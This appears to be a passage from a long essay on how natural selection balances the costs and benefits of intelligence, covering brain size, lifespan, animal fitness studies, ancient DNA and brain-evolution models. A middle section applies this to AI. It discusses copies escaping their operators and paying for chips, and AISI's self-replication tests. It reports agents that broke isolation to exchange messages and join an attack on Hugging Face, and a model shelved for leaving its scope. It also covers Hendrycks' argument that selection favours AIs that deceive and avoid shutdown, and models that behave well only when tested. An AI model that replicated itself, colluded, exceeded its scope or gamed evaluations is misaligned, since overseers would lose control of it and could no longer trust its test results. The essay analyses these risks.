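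Kaplan and Robson made a fuller version of this calculation by combining what foragers produce and eat at each age with chimpanzee death rates. They found that the average person would eat more over a lifetime than they produced, so the population could not feed itself. Arthur Robson, an economist, had already concluded in 2001, in a passage quoted by the economics website Econlib, that foragers could not have recouped their investment in children unless death rates had fallen. Econlib compares parents to firms, which give away free samples only if they expect to stay in business long enough to earn the money back.

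Kaplan and Robson also built a mathematical model in which natural selection sets brain size and lifespan together. A brain of size K has a cost C(K) at the start of life. V(K) is the food surplus that a child who survives infancy can expect to produce over the rest of its life, allowing for the chance of dying at each age, and p is the chance of surviving infancy. If the population neither grows nor shrinks, the best brain size satisfies

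p × V′(K) = C′(K)

This is the earlier condition that marginal benefit equals marginal cost, with the benefit spread over a lifetime. Individuals in the model can also use energy to stay alive, for example by fighting infection. A larger brain makes later years more productive, which makes survival more valuable, and a longer life makes a larger brain more worthwhile. When Kaplan and Robson made the environment harder to learn, so that people produced less when young and more when older, the optimal brain size and the optimal amount of energy used for survival both rose. Robson and Kaplan (2003), in *The Evolution of Human Life Expectancy and Intelligence in Hunter-Gatherer Economies*, likewise expect brain size and life expectancy to have increased together.

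Kaplan and Robson assumed that the returns to brain size diminish, so their model is not evidence that they do. It does show another way for the stopping point to move. If predators killed fewer adults, selection would favour a larger brain even if a brain of a given size brought in no more food per day than before.

The evidence from other species fits the theory only loosely. Across 91 species of primates, Kaplan and Robson found that those with larger home ranges had larger brains for their body size, and that those with larger brains lived longer. Contrary to their expectation, the share of fruit in the diet made no significant difference. These are correlations, and the guppy experiment had the opposite result, with large-brained fish dying younger. The two findings are compatible, because the guppy breeders selected only for brain size, so longer life had no chance to evolve alongside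 it. But the experiment shows that a larger brain does not lengthen life by itself.

### What reproduction means for a model

Software has no childhood in this sense, because a copy of a trained model already has all the skills of the original. How many resources software needs to "reproduce" depends on what counts as reproduction. A developer can train a new model or modify an existing one, and an operator can start another copy of a model. A running copy might also obtain computers for itself, without an operator.

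The largest version of Meta's Llama 3 gives a rough idea of the amounts involved. It has 405 billion parameters and, in compressed form, runs on eight chips of the type Meta used to train it. The table assumes an illustrative rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

| Event | Time | Chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model (54 days of the run) | 54 days | 16,000 | $41 million |
| Loading a copy over a fast connection | 5 to 6 minutes | 8 | under $2 |
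| Running that copy | as long as wanted | 8 | $16 an hour |

The training figure excludes staff, data, failed experiments and the rest of the run, and the largest training runs now use far more computing. Even so, the chip time in those 54 days could run one copy for almost 300 years. As soon as training ended, the same 16,000 chips could run 2,000 copies at once.

Modifying a model takes far less computation than training one. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) used a single chip for 24 hours to adapt a model with 65 billion parameters to follow instructions. The adapted model behaved differently but kept nearly all of the original's knowledge.

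Adding an agent can cost even less than adding a copy of the model. Once the model is loaded on a set of chips, it can process requests from many agents in the same batch, and each agent has its own task and record of what it has done. Until the chips are full, adding another agent may therefore take seconds and cost only a fraction of the $16 an hour.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes about 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. A society of foragers would have needed a generation to raise and train 1,200 more skilled hunters.

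Because a trained model is so easy to copy, the chip time used to train it is spread over every copy. If 2,000 copies of the Llama model run for a year, the 54 days of training add about 15% to the chip time used to run them. If only one copy ran for that year, training would have taken nearly 300 times as much chip time as running it. An improvement that would take far too much chip time to justify for one copy can be well worth making for thousands, whereas a person's twenty years of learning train only one brain.

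Kaplan and Robson's equation multiplies the benefit of a larger brain by the chance that one child survives. A software developer instead multiplies the benefit by the number of copies and the hours each one runs. This favours putting more resources into training a model than parents could have evolved to put into raising a child. It does not favour unlimited size, because a model with more parameters usually needs more chips for each copy, and the developer pays for those chips every hour the copy runs.

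### Copies that support themselves

At the assumed price, a copy of the Llama model that escaped its operator would have to earn or steal $384 a day for chips. A smaller model would need less money but would probably have more trouble getting it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the skills a model would need to replicate itself. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded on these tests less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI judged that models were still unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It also cautioned that a model could pass every test of the separate skills and still fail to replicate.

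These rates are more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since, so today's models would probably score higher. A model that is able to replicate also may not be inclined to. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* notes that AISI had not yet found evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

A model's fitness, meaning how many copies run and for how long, depends on people until copies can support themselves. It also works differently from an animal's. Exact copies of a model do not vary, so selection acts only between different models and modified versions. A new model may inherit its predecessor's code, training data and methods but none of its parameters. A model that nobody runs is not extinct as long as someone keeps the file.

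### Who decides which models run

Developers decide which models to train and release, and customers decide which ones to pay for. Both care about price and reliability as well as ability. Suppose one model completes 95% of a customer's tasks and costs $1 per task, while another completes 90% and costs $0.20 per task. If a failure costs $5 to fix, the average cost per task is $1.25 with the first model and $0.70 with the second, so the customer should choose the second. If a failure costs $100, the averages are $6.00 and $10.20, so the customer should choose the first. The averages are equal when a failure costs $16.

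Developers compete on price as well as ability. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, which combines the results of many tests into one index, scored Anthropic's flagship Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and the lower-priced Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 56. Sonnet reached that score at its highest effort setting, which uses more computing per task and reduces the saving. A month earlier, Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic's Opus 4.8* (2026) described an experimental version of V4 Flash, one of the smaller models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When a cheaper model and a more expensive one can do the same work, the cheaper one may well end up with more copies.

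A developer can also make fewer copies of a model because it does not trust the model. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its given scope in internal tests. Whatever its abilities, the model will have fewer copies than if it had behaved better.

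However, the number of copies of a model is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. A cheap model that answers millions of routine questions has high fitness but may have little power. A single copy of a more capable model could do great harm if it had access to the right systems, even inside the company that decided not to release it.

### Selfish or domesticated

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, expects natural selection to make AI systems dangerous. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that AI systems meet the requirements for natural selection because they vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others. Hendrycks expects companies and armies that insist on checking every decision to fall behind those that give their systems more freedom. Over time, he argues, the systems that spread most will be those that are good at gaining influence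 and avoiding being shut down, including by deception. They would be "selfish" in the biologist's sense of promoting their own spread at the expense of others, whether or not they had feelings.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that this is the wrong kind of selection. Wolves evolved to serve their own reproduction, but people bred dogs to be useful and obedient. Developers and customers likewise select AI systems for a purpose and can select against aggression and disobedience. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems would become very dangerous if they went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

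The shelving of Astra looks like domestication, since a developer rejected a model for disobedience. But breeders can select only on what they observe. A model that behaved well in tests and badly elsewhere would pass, and a more intelligent model might be better at telling the difference, whereas dogs never worked out what their breeders were testing for. The attack on Hugging Face also shows that systems can do harm while people still control which ones run. Boudry and Friederich are right that people do the selecting at present, but their reply depends on how good developers' tests are and whether developers will act on the results when a competitor might not.

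Domestication can also push a trait past the point where natural selection would stop it. Bulldogs have such large heads that vets deliver most of their litters by caesarean. A British survey, *Proportion of litters of purebred dogs born by caesarean section* (Evans and Adams, 2010), put the figure at 86%. The breed survives because owners pay for the surgery. Similarly, people can pay for a model to be more intelligent than its own earnings could support.

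In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2026) is more optimistic than Hendrycks, even about AI systems that evolve on their own. He starts from the finding that people's well-being tends to rise only with the logarithm of their income. A forager who has killed a large animal gains little from eating the last of the meat, but a share of it could save a neighbour who caught nothing and who may return the favour. Such favours matter because hunting is unreliable. Hadza hunters of large game succeed on average only once in 37 days of hunting in the wet season. Vallstrom argues that highly advanced AI systems would also have more resources than they could benefit from, and so would tend to cooperate and see no reason to colonise whole galaxies. That might explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations.

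The argument is speculative, and it concerns the returns to material resources, not to intelligence. Sharing also benefits the giver only if the recipient can give something back, and people might have little to offer a system far more capable than they are. The larger problem is that natural selection favors reproduction, not well-being, and a system that has all the resources it can use itself could still use more to run copies.

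### Dividing computing power among agents

To see how much difference copying makes, suppose an operator has 100 units of computing power, and an agent with x units does ln(1 + x) units of work. A single agent with all 100 units does 4.6 units of work. Ten agents with 10 units each do 2.4 apiece, or 24 in total. A hundred agents with 1 unit each do 0.69 apiece, or 69 in total. The operator gains more by starting another agent when returns diminish more sharply for a single one.

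In this version, the operator should go on dividing for ever, though the total never exceeds 100. Real agents need some computing just to get started, for example to read their instructions. If each agent uses 4 units in this way, N agents have 100/N − 4 units each for useful work, and together they do

N × ln(1 + 100/N − 4)

| Agents | Total work without overhead | Total work with 4 units of overhead each |
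|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 15.2 | 14.2 |
| 10 | 24.0 | 19.5 |
| 12 | 26.8 | 20.1 |
| 13 | 28.1 | 20.1 |
| 20 | 35.8 | 13.9 |
| 25 | 40.2 | 0 |

The best number of agents is now 12 or 13. Each gets about 8 units and uses half of them for overhead. With 25 agents, overhead uses up all the units.

If the operator doubles the computing power to 200 units, the best number of agents doubles to about 25, and total work doubles to about 40. Total work rises in proportion to computing power even though each agent has diminishing returns. This is true even under Vallstrom's strict definition, because the logarithm meets it. By that definition, returns diminish only if the benefit grows more slowly than any root of the resources, such as the square root or the tenth root.

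Biologists use the same calculation for parents. In *The Optimal Balance between Size and Number of Offspring*, Smith and Fretwell (1974) showed that a parent with a fixed amount of energy should give each offspring the amount that yields the most fitness per unit of energy. The overhead for a human child includes many years of food before the child can support itself, so the best number of children is small. Copying software can involve an overhead of a few minutes of loading and a page of instructions.

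The calculation assumes that the agents' contributions can be added together. They can if each agent processes different invoices, but if all 13 find the same error in a program, they have done little more than one agent would. The calculation also assumes that overhead per agent stays the same as the group grows, which is untrue of teams that have to coordinate.

Some tasks are also beyond any weak agent. Suppose only an agent with at least 50 units can prove a certain theorem. The operator can then run two agents that can prove it, whereas a hundred agents with 1 unit each will never finish unless someone splits the proof into steps that each can manage.

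## Whether cleverer animals and people leave more offspring

If natural selection has already balanced the benefits of intelligence against its disadvantages, a slightly cleverer animal should leave about as many offspring as its neighbours. Biologists can check this by giving many animals of one species the same test and then recording how long each one lives and how many young it raises.

Madden, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?*, reviewed 45 studies of how animals' performance on cognitive tests relates to their fitness, covering 26 species, most of them birds. The tests measured, for example, how quickly an animal learned to tell shapes apart or how accurately it remembered a location. Some studies measured fitness by survival to the next year or the number of fledglings, others by less direct signs of success such as efficient foraging.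 Of the 211 relationships reported, 149 (71%) were not statistically significant. Animals that did better on the test had higher fitness in 48 cases and lower fitness in 14.

*The quick are the dead* reports one negative result. Researchers reared pheasants, tested them and released them, and the birds that were slower to reverse a learned association survived longer in the wild. Madden and colleagues could not determine whether such results occur because cognition uses energy, because some other ability is lost, or because being slow to change is an advantage.

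### What a count of studies can establish

Madden and colleagues had planned a meta-analysis, which would have averaged the effect sizes, but concluded that the data could not support a robust one. They used vote counting instead, classifying each relationship as positive, negative or neutral according to whether the original researchers had reported it as significant and in which direction.

Vote-counting can hide a real effect. Suppose test scores correlate weakly with survival (r = 0.15) in every species, and each study tests 40 animals. Only about 15% of the studies would find a significant relationship. A vote count would then class the other 85% as neutral, even though ability mattered in every species.

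Chance alone does not easily explain the 48 significant positive results and 14 significant negative ones. If cognition had no effect on fitness and the 211 tests were independent, about five of each would occur by chance. But journals have tended to reject null results, so the published studies probably overstate the link. Larger studies were also less likely to report a significant relationship, although a real effect should be easier to detect in a larger sample. And 43 of the 62 significant relationships held only with some restriction, such as for one sex or age group. None of the researchers had registered their analysis in advance, so some may have searched their data until they found a group that gave a result.

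Cleverness was linked with survival more often than with reproduction. After allowing for other differences between studies, Madden and colleagues put the chance of a significant result at 43% for survival and 9% for reproduction, though both estimates are very uncertain. Part of the gap may come from poor measurement. No study recorded how many young an animal raised over its whole life. The best studies counted those that reached independence in a single year, which is a poor guide to the lifetime total for an animal that breeds for ten years. A real trade-off could produce the same pattern. In breeding experiments by Kotrschal and colleagues, large-brained female guppies survived predators better, but large-brained fish had fewer young.

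Tests of broad abilities, such as solving an unfamiliar problem, were more likely to show a link with fitness than tests of one narrow skill. A broad test draws on many skills, any of which might matter in the wild. This difference is mild evidence that selection acts on abilities broader than single skills, but only 17 of the 211 relationships involved a measure of general ability that combined several tests.

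Even a reliable positive correlation between cleverness and number of offspring would not show that selection favours cleverness. A bird with parasites may learn slowly and die young because it is ill. Curing it would improve both its learning and its chances of survival, but breeding from better learners would not necessarily produce birds that live longer.

### Why the slope is small near an optimum

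A species near its optimum should also show a weak relationship, however valuable intelligence is. In the earlier example, x units of cognition add 10 ln(1 + x) to fitness and subtract 2x, so the optimum is x = 4. The table shows net fitness on either side of this optimum.

| Cognition x | Benefit | Cost | Net fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.0 | 4 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 13.9 | 6 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 16.1 | 8 | 8.1 |
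| 5 | 17.9 | 10 | 7.9 |
| 6 | 19.5 | 12 | 7.5 |

Between x = 3 and x = 5, the benefit rises by 4.1 and the cost by 4.0, so net fitness hardly changes. A biologist who tested animals across this range and fitted a straight line to the results would find almost no slope, just as they would if cognition had no benefit and no cost.

To tell these cases apart, the biologist would have to look for a peak, which takes many more animals. Suppose an animal one standard deviation above or below the optimum leaves 5% fewer offspring, and luck makes the standard deviation of offspring number equal to its average. The biologist would need to test about 1,600 animals to have an 80% chance of detecting the curve. Few field studies of cognition can test that many. The vote count by Madden and colleagues could not have revealed a peak either, because it sorted relationships only into positive, negative and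 neutral.

Selection may also have removed the differences it once acted on. If every jay in a forest can remember where it buried its food, studying those jays will not show how badly a forgetful one would do.

### Comparing species

Brain size differs far more between species than within them, so comparing species might reveal effects that can't be seen within a single species. In *Big-brained birds survive better in nature*, Sol, Székely and colleagues (2007) found that adult birds die at lower rates in species with larger brains for their body size. They interpret this as support for the "cognitive buffer hypothesis", which holds that a large brain lets an animal respond flexibly to dangers and shortages it has not met before.

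About half of all spruce grouse die in an average year, but only about 10% of cockatoos do, according to Harvard Gazette's *Big brains better for birds* (2007). At those rates, an adult grouse would average about two breeding seasons and a cockatoo about ten. A grouse that raised five times as many young each season would leave as many over its life as a cockatoo. The researchers had not found unambiguous proof that birds survive by changing their behaviour.

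Whether a larger brain helps depends on where a bird lives. Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, compared more than 1,200 species and found that larger brains were more common where plant growth varied more over time. But *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* points out that some small-brained birds, including grouse, live in such places all year. Spruce grouse survive the winter on conifer needles, which are hard to digest but easy to find. The same habitat can thus have two fitness peaks, one for large-brained birds that find better food and one for small-brained birds that can live on poorer food.

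*Slowly but Surely* (Song and van Schaik, 2025) summarises earlier comparisons of primates and similar mammals. In species whose brains were one standard deviation larger for their body size, females first gave birth 0.6 standard deviations later and had 0.5 standard deviations fewer births a year, while maximum lifespan was only 0.2 standard deviations longer. On these figures alone, a larger brain looks like a disadvantage. Populations of the primates with the largest brains would barely grow even if no animal died early.

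Song and van Schaik looked for a benefit of larger brains that earlier comparisons had missed, and found that more of the young survived. Across 18 species of wild primates, a brain one standard deviation larger for body size was associated with survival to maturity about 0.77 standard deviations higher. Higher survival could make up for slow breeding. If a female has five infants, half of them daughters, and 40% of infants reach maturity, she leaves one adult daughter on average. If a larger brain reduced her births to four, 50% of her infants would have to reach maturity for her to leave as many.

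The advantage was already present in the first year of life, when an infant can do little for itself, so Song and van Schaik credit the parents' skill in feeding and protecting it. But eighteen species is a small sample, and slow breeding might explain the result even if the brain has no effect. A mother who has fewer young and takes fewer risks is less likely to die while her infant still depends on her.

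### Brain size and extinction

Slow breeding is dangerous when something new starts killing adults. Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, compared the brain sizes of 474 mammal species with their status on the Red List, the international register of threatened species. They used path analysis, which represents possible causes as arrows between traits and tests which set of arrows fits the data. This method can distinguish a direct effect of brain size from one that acts through another trait.

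In the best-fitting model, larger brains led to longer pregnancies and later weaning, which in turn raised the risk of extinction. Once the analysis included these traits, brain size had no detectable direct effect on that risk across all mammals, but among the 94 primates it also raised the risk directly. Among the 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit, those with longer pregnancies and later weaning were again at greater risk. Large-brained mammals cannot quickly replace many adults lost to hunting.

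The relationship seems to have been different in the past. UT Austin's *A big brain was a good thing for ancient carnivores* describes the biologist Abelson's research on the previous 40 million years. For most carnivores, such as those about the size of a weasel, a doubling of brain size went with considerably lower odds of extinction, but for the largest tenth of species it made little difference. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* likewise reports that, among mammals of similar size, the species that died out during and after the last ice age had smaller brains than those still alive. Abelson thinks people have since changed what makes a species likely to go extinct.

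None of these comparisons measures how a slightly larger brain affects an individual's success. In a species whose numbers are stable over the long run, a pair leaves two surviving offspring on average, whether they are small-brained grouse or large-brained cockatoos. Extinction risk also concerns whole populations, and selection among individuals can favour a trait that makes the population more likely to die out.

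### Ancient DNA and the genetics of schooling

For people, geneticists can look for selection in DNA. Thousands of variants each have a tiny statistical association with a trait such as years of schooling, and researchers combine them into a polygenic score:

S = β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + β₃g₃ + …

Here g is the number of copies of a variant that a person carries (0, 1 or 2), and β is the strength of its association with the trait in living people. If the average score in a population rises over many generations by more than migration and chance can explain, selection probably favoured something that those variants affect.

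Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. The average genetic score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations in ten thousand years, and the genetic score for years of schooling rose by 0.63. Most of the rise happened before about 2,000 years ago.

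Migration can produce a false signal of selection. If farmers happened to carry more of the variants now associated with schooling, for reasons unrelated to selection, then their moving into Europe and mixing with the hunter-gatherers there would have raised the average score in Europe, even though no one had more children because of those variants. This error can be large, as it was for height. When Akbari and colleagues ignored ancestry, the height score appeared to change over time, and the change was highly significant (p = 7 × 10⁻¹⁵⁹). When they compared each person with others of similar ancestry, it was no longer significant (p = 0.21). *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians*, which uses more than 1,600 ancient genomes, also attributes the height difference between northern and southern Europe to ancestry instead of selection.

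The schooling result passed two further checks. Akbari and colleagues recalculated the score using associations measured in East Asia, where the history of migration is unrelated to Europe's, and it still rose. They also used associations measured within families, which differences in ancestry cannot bias because siblings have the same parents. The score still rose, but the result was only weakly significant (p = 0.027) because family studies are much smaller.

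Which trait selection favoured is much less clear. It cannot have acted on years of schooling in societies without writing. Today, schooling depends on health, persistence and family circumstances as well as intelligence. When Akbari and colleagues separated the variants linked to cognition from those linked to schooling in other ways, both groups showed selection, and they could not distinguish the two signals. Many of the same variants are also associated with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection might have acted on metabolism and changed the schooling score as a side effect. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* cautions that performance on intelligence tests also partly reflects western education.

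Variants associated with brain volume showed no sign of selection. If selection did favour better cognition in these millennia, it seems to have done so without making brains larger.

A steady rise also suggests that the population was not at its optimum. Farming changed what people ate, how they lived and which diseases they caught. Such changes can move the optimum for many traits at once. The signal declined in the last 2,000 years, which may mean that the population had nearly reached its new optimum or that conditions had changed again.

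### The decline in Iceland

In twentieth-century Iceland, by contrast, selection worked against genetic variants associated with more schooling. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, calculated a genetic score for schooling for 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975 and looked up their children in the national genealogy. Each additional standard deviation in the score was associated with 0.084 fewer children for women and 0.054 fewer for men. Women had 2.84 children on average, so the difference for them was about 3%.

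Such a small difference still changes the population. Each parent passes on half of their genes, so the mothers' contribution to the change in the average score per generation is

½ × (−0.084 / 2.84) ≈ −0.015 standard deviations

The fathers contribute about −0.010. Kong and colleagues estimated a decline of about 0.010 standard deviations per decade, after allowing for generation length and for high scorers' tendency to have children later. They obtained a similar figure, 0.012, from the scores of people born since 1940.

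Iceland's decline is much faster than the ancient rise, which was 0.63 standard deviations in ten thousand years, or an average of 0.0006 per decade. At Iceland's rate, the decline would undo that rise in about six centuries. The comparison is rough, since the two studies built their scores from different data and Iceland's rate may not last.

The score is a poor guide to any individual's intelligence. It explained 3.74% of the variation in schooling among Icelanders, a correlation of about 0.19. A person who scores one standard deviation above average would be expected to have only about eight more months of schooling than average, and schooling is itself an imperfect sign of intelligence.

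Nearly all of the difference in family size came from very young parents. When Kong and colleagues excluded children born to mothers aged 21 or younger, women with high and low scores had the same number. High scorers had fewer children in their twenties and made up for it after 30. Time spent in school explains only part of the relationship, which shrank from 0.097 to 0.071 fewer children when the researchers adjusted for how much schooling each woman in a smaller sample had completed. The variants must also affect when people start a family in some other way, perhaps through health, temperament or plans for the future.

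Participants one standard deviation higher on the same score had about 8% higher odds of still being alive in 2016. Most of the deaths were among people born before 1940, who had already finished having children, so living longer added little to their fitness.

### Swedish and Norwegian men

Direct tests of intelligence give different results. Sweden used to test nearly all young men for military service. Kolk and Barclay (2019), in *Cognitive ability and fertility among Swedish men born 1951–1967*, linked the men's scores to records of their children and found that men with higher scores had more children. When they compared brothers, which removes differences between families, men in the lowest category of scores had 0.56 fewer children than men with an IQ of 100, and men in the highest category had 0.09 more.

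Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2023), in *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability*, studied men in Norway born between 1950 and 1981. Men who scored high on cognitive tests became fathers later but ended up with more children, mainly because many of the lowest-scoring men had none. Among men who already had several children, low scorers were more likely to have another.

These results are compatible with the Icelandic ones because an ability test measures something different from a genetic score based on variants associated with schooling. Similarly, among Icelandic men, each extra year of schooling was associated with slightly more children (0.011) after the researchers adjusted for the genetic score, while a higher score was still associated with fewer. The military data also exclude women, who have more difficulty making up for a late start to parenthood.

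Contraception and long schooling make all of these figures a poor guide to earlier times. Without contraception, the number of children who grew up depended heavily on how many their parents could feed and keep healthy, and skill could help parents do both. Couples who can choose how many children to have often stop at two, even if they could support more. A woman who stays in education until 25 postpones her first child for a reason no forager had. Modern fertility therefore reflects how people with different abilities respond to schools, careers and birth control. It shows which genetic variants are spreading now, but not how useful intelligence was while human brains were evolving to be larger.

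### Flat, rising or peaked

In the Swedish data, the number of children rises steeply from the lowest scores to the average and then almost levels off, which is the pattern people usually mean by diminishing returns. But much of the rise may reflect disability, poor health or difficulty finding a partner among the lowest scorers, and the levelling off may reflect how many children couples want. Within animal species, the relationship looks flat or slightly rising, and a slight rise could be one side of a peak that the samples are too small to reveal. Only the ancient DNA gives good evidence of a sustained slope, but it is uncertain which trait was under selection.

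Even a perfectly measured peak would not show whether the benefits of cognition diminish. Benefit curves with and without diminishing returns can put the optimum at the same point, as the earlier examples showed, and fitness can decline on either side of it at almost the same rate. The species in the example above peaks at x = 4, and so does one in which each unit of cognition brings a benefit of 2 and x units together reduce fitness by 0.4x + 0.2x². The table gives net fitness for both species relative to the peak.

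| Cognition x | Diminishing benefit, constant cost per unit | Constant benefit, rising cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.23 | −0.20 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.18 | −0.20 |

Returns to intelligence diminish in only one of the two species, but no realistic count of offspring could distinguish these two columns. To tell them apart, a biologist would have to measure the benefits of intelligence separately from its drawbacks, for example by recording how much more food an animal obtains per hour as its skill rises.

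## Models of how brain size evolved

Mathematical models can represent the benefits and drawbacks of a larger brain separately. *A model for brain life history evolution* (González-Forero, Faulwasser and Lehmann, 2017) uses measurements of the human body's energy needs and an assumed relation between skill and food to calculate the brain size that natural selection would produce. Later versions of the model added cooperation and competition and followed the brain's growth over evolutionary time.

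### How energy becomes skill

The model follows a female from birth to menopause. It divides her body into brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. All three use energy for upkeep, and the rest goes into growth. Her genes determine how much of this surplus each part gets at each age, and natural selection acts on those genes.

A kilogram of brain uses 313 megajoules (MJ) of energy a year, or about 205 kilocalories a day, while a kilogram of other tissue uses 30 MJ a year. Brain tissue also takes about ten times as much energy to grow, at 124 MJ per kilogram compared with 12.

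The brain spends half of its energy on learning and remembering skills for obtaining food. The researchers express the energy used by memory per unit of stored information, so they measure skill in terabytes (TB). Skill x grows at the rate

dx/dt = (½B − mx) / k

where B is the energy the brain uses in a year, m is the energy needed to remember one terabyte for a year, and k is the energy needed to learn one. As skill accumulates, remembering it takes up more of the budget, until nothing is left for further learning. Skill then levels off at ½B/m. If memory uses 50 MJ per terabyte a year, each kilogram of brain can hold about 3.1 TB.

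A brain twice as large therefore holds twice as much skill, so the model has no diminishing returns from brain tissue to skill. They all arise in the next step, from skill to food. A female's energy use at rest is

energy = K × E × (body mass)^0.74

where K is a constant and E is her efficiency, the energy she obtains as a share of the most she could obtain. A woman who weighed 51 kilograms and had an efficiency of 100% would have about 2,400 MJ a year. Her fertility is proportional to the mass of her mature ovarian follicles, which contain the eggs, and these use far more energy per kilogram than the brain does. A larger brain can increase her fertility only by obtaining the energy to grow and maintain more follicles.

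### Strongly and weakly diminishing returns of learning

Efficiency depends on a person's competence c and the difficulty α of obtaining food:

E = c / (c + α)

Children also get help from their mothers. In the version of the model from *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018), a child who fails to obtain food receives a fraction φ of the maximum from her mother, which adds φα/(c + α) to her efficiency. The fraction φ halves about every three and a half years.

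The researchers tried two relations between skill and competence:

Power: c = x^γ

Exponential: c = exp(γx)

Here γ measures how effective skill is. For the power function, González-Forero and Gardner set γ to 1.4 and α to 1, and newborns start with 1 TB of skill. For the exponential function, they set γ to 0.6 and α to 1.15, and newborns start with no skill. The table shows efficiency without a mother's help, calculated from these values.

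| Skill learned since birth (TB) | Power: efficiency | Gain from the last terabyte (points) | Exponential: efficiency | Gain from the last terabyte (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | – | 46.5% | – |
| 1 | 72.5% | 22.5 | 61.3% | 14.8 |
| 2 | 82.3% | 9.8 | 74.3% | 13.0 |
| 3 | 87.4% | 5.1 | 84.0% | 9.8 |
| 4 | 90.5% | 3.0 | 90.6% | 6.5 |
| 5 | 92.5% | 2.0 | 94.6% | 4.0 |
| 9 | 96.2% | 0.6 | 99.5% | 0.4 |

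The fourth terabyte adds about a seventh as much as the first on the power curve, and almost half as much on the exponential curve. González-Forero calls these strongly and weakly diminishing returns of learning. With weakly diminishing returns, a girl who already knows a lot still gains substantially by learning more, so it is worthwhile to grow a brain that can hold more.

The names fit the curves only over the range of skill that people in the model reach. By the ninth terabyte, the exponential curve adds less than the power curve. Both curves also level off, because nobody can obtain more than 100% of the maximum.

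### Which challenges favour a large brain

In the 2017 version of the model, each female obtained food with help only from her mother. The power curve produced an adult brain of 1.02 kilograms in a body of 53 kilograms, and the exponential curve produced a brain of 1.53 kilograms in a body of 68 kilograms. Living women have brains that average about 1.31 kilograms and bodies that average about 51 kilograms.

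In González-Forero and colleagues' model, large brains evolved when food was moderately hard to obtain and skills were moderately effective. If food is easy to get or skills are very effective, a small brain can hold all the skill a person needs. If food is too hard to get, learning brings in too little energy to maintain a large brain. Even in this model, a larger brain does not always mean a more skilled person, because larger brains also evolved when memory used more energy and storing the same skill therefore took more tissue.

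González-Forero and Gardner added three social challenges, in which a female works with a partner to obtain food, competes for it against one rival, or competes alongside a partner against two rivals. They searched for the mix of challenges that best reproduced the brain and body of a living woman. In the best match, people faced nature alone 60% of the time, cooperated against nature 30% of the time and competed as pairs 10% of the time, with no competition between individuals. The adult brain in this match weighed 1.28 kilograms. Only the exponential curve produced brains and bodies of human size.

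To see why the mixture matters, suppose one woman in this population has a brain 10% larger than everyone else's. The extra tissue uses 40 MJ a year and lets her hold 0.4 TB more skill. The table shows how much extra energy she obtains as an adult, calculated from the model's equations for a 51-kilogram body.

| Challenge | Curve | Extra energy obtained (MJ a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone against nature | Exponential | 45 |
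| With a partner against nature | Exponential | 23 |
| Alone against a rival | Exponential | 144 |
| With a partner against two rivals | Exponential | 71 |
| Best-matching mixture (60%, 30%, 10%) | Exponential | 41 |
| Alone against nature | Power | 23 |

In the best-matching mixture, the extra energy barely covers the 40 MJ of upkeep, as expected near the point where selection stops. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out the energy needed to grow the brain and everything that happens in childhood. On the power curve, the extra energy does not cover the upkeep of a brain this size.

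The difference between 45 and 23 comes only partly from the shape of the curve, because González-Forero and Gardner also used different values for several other quantities with each curve. Memory uses 50 MJ per terabyte a year with the exponential curve and 36 with the power curve, so a kilogram of brain holds 3.1 TB with the first and 4.3 TB with the second. If memory used 50 MJ in both cases, the last figure in the table would be 34 instead of 23, so the assumed energy use of memory accounts for about half of the difference.

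### Partners and rivals

Cooperation alone works against large brains in the model because people can rely on their partners' skill. In the best-matching version, a pair's skill is the geometric mean of the two partners' skills, √(xy). If one partner's skill rises by 10%, the pair's rises by only about 5%. That partner therefore gets only about half the benefit from a larger brain that she would have had alone, although she still has to supply all the energy it uses.

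Consistent with this result, naked mole-rats are the most specialised cooperators among mole-rats and have the smallest brains for their size. But mammals whose young receive care from animals other than the mother tend to have larger brains. González-Forero and Gardner reply that their model concerns cooperation between individuals of the same age, while this care goes to the young. The distinction is reasonable, but it means that the result does not apply to the food that adults give children, which helps supply the energy a large brain needs.

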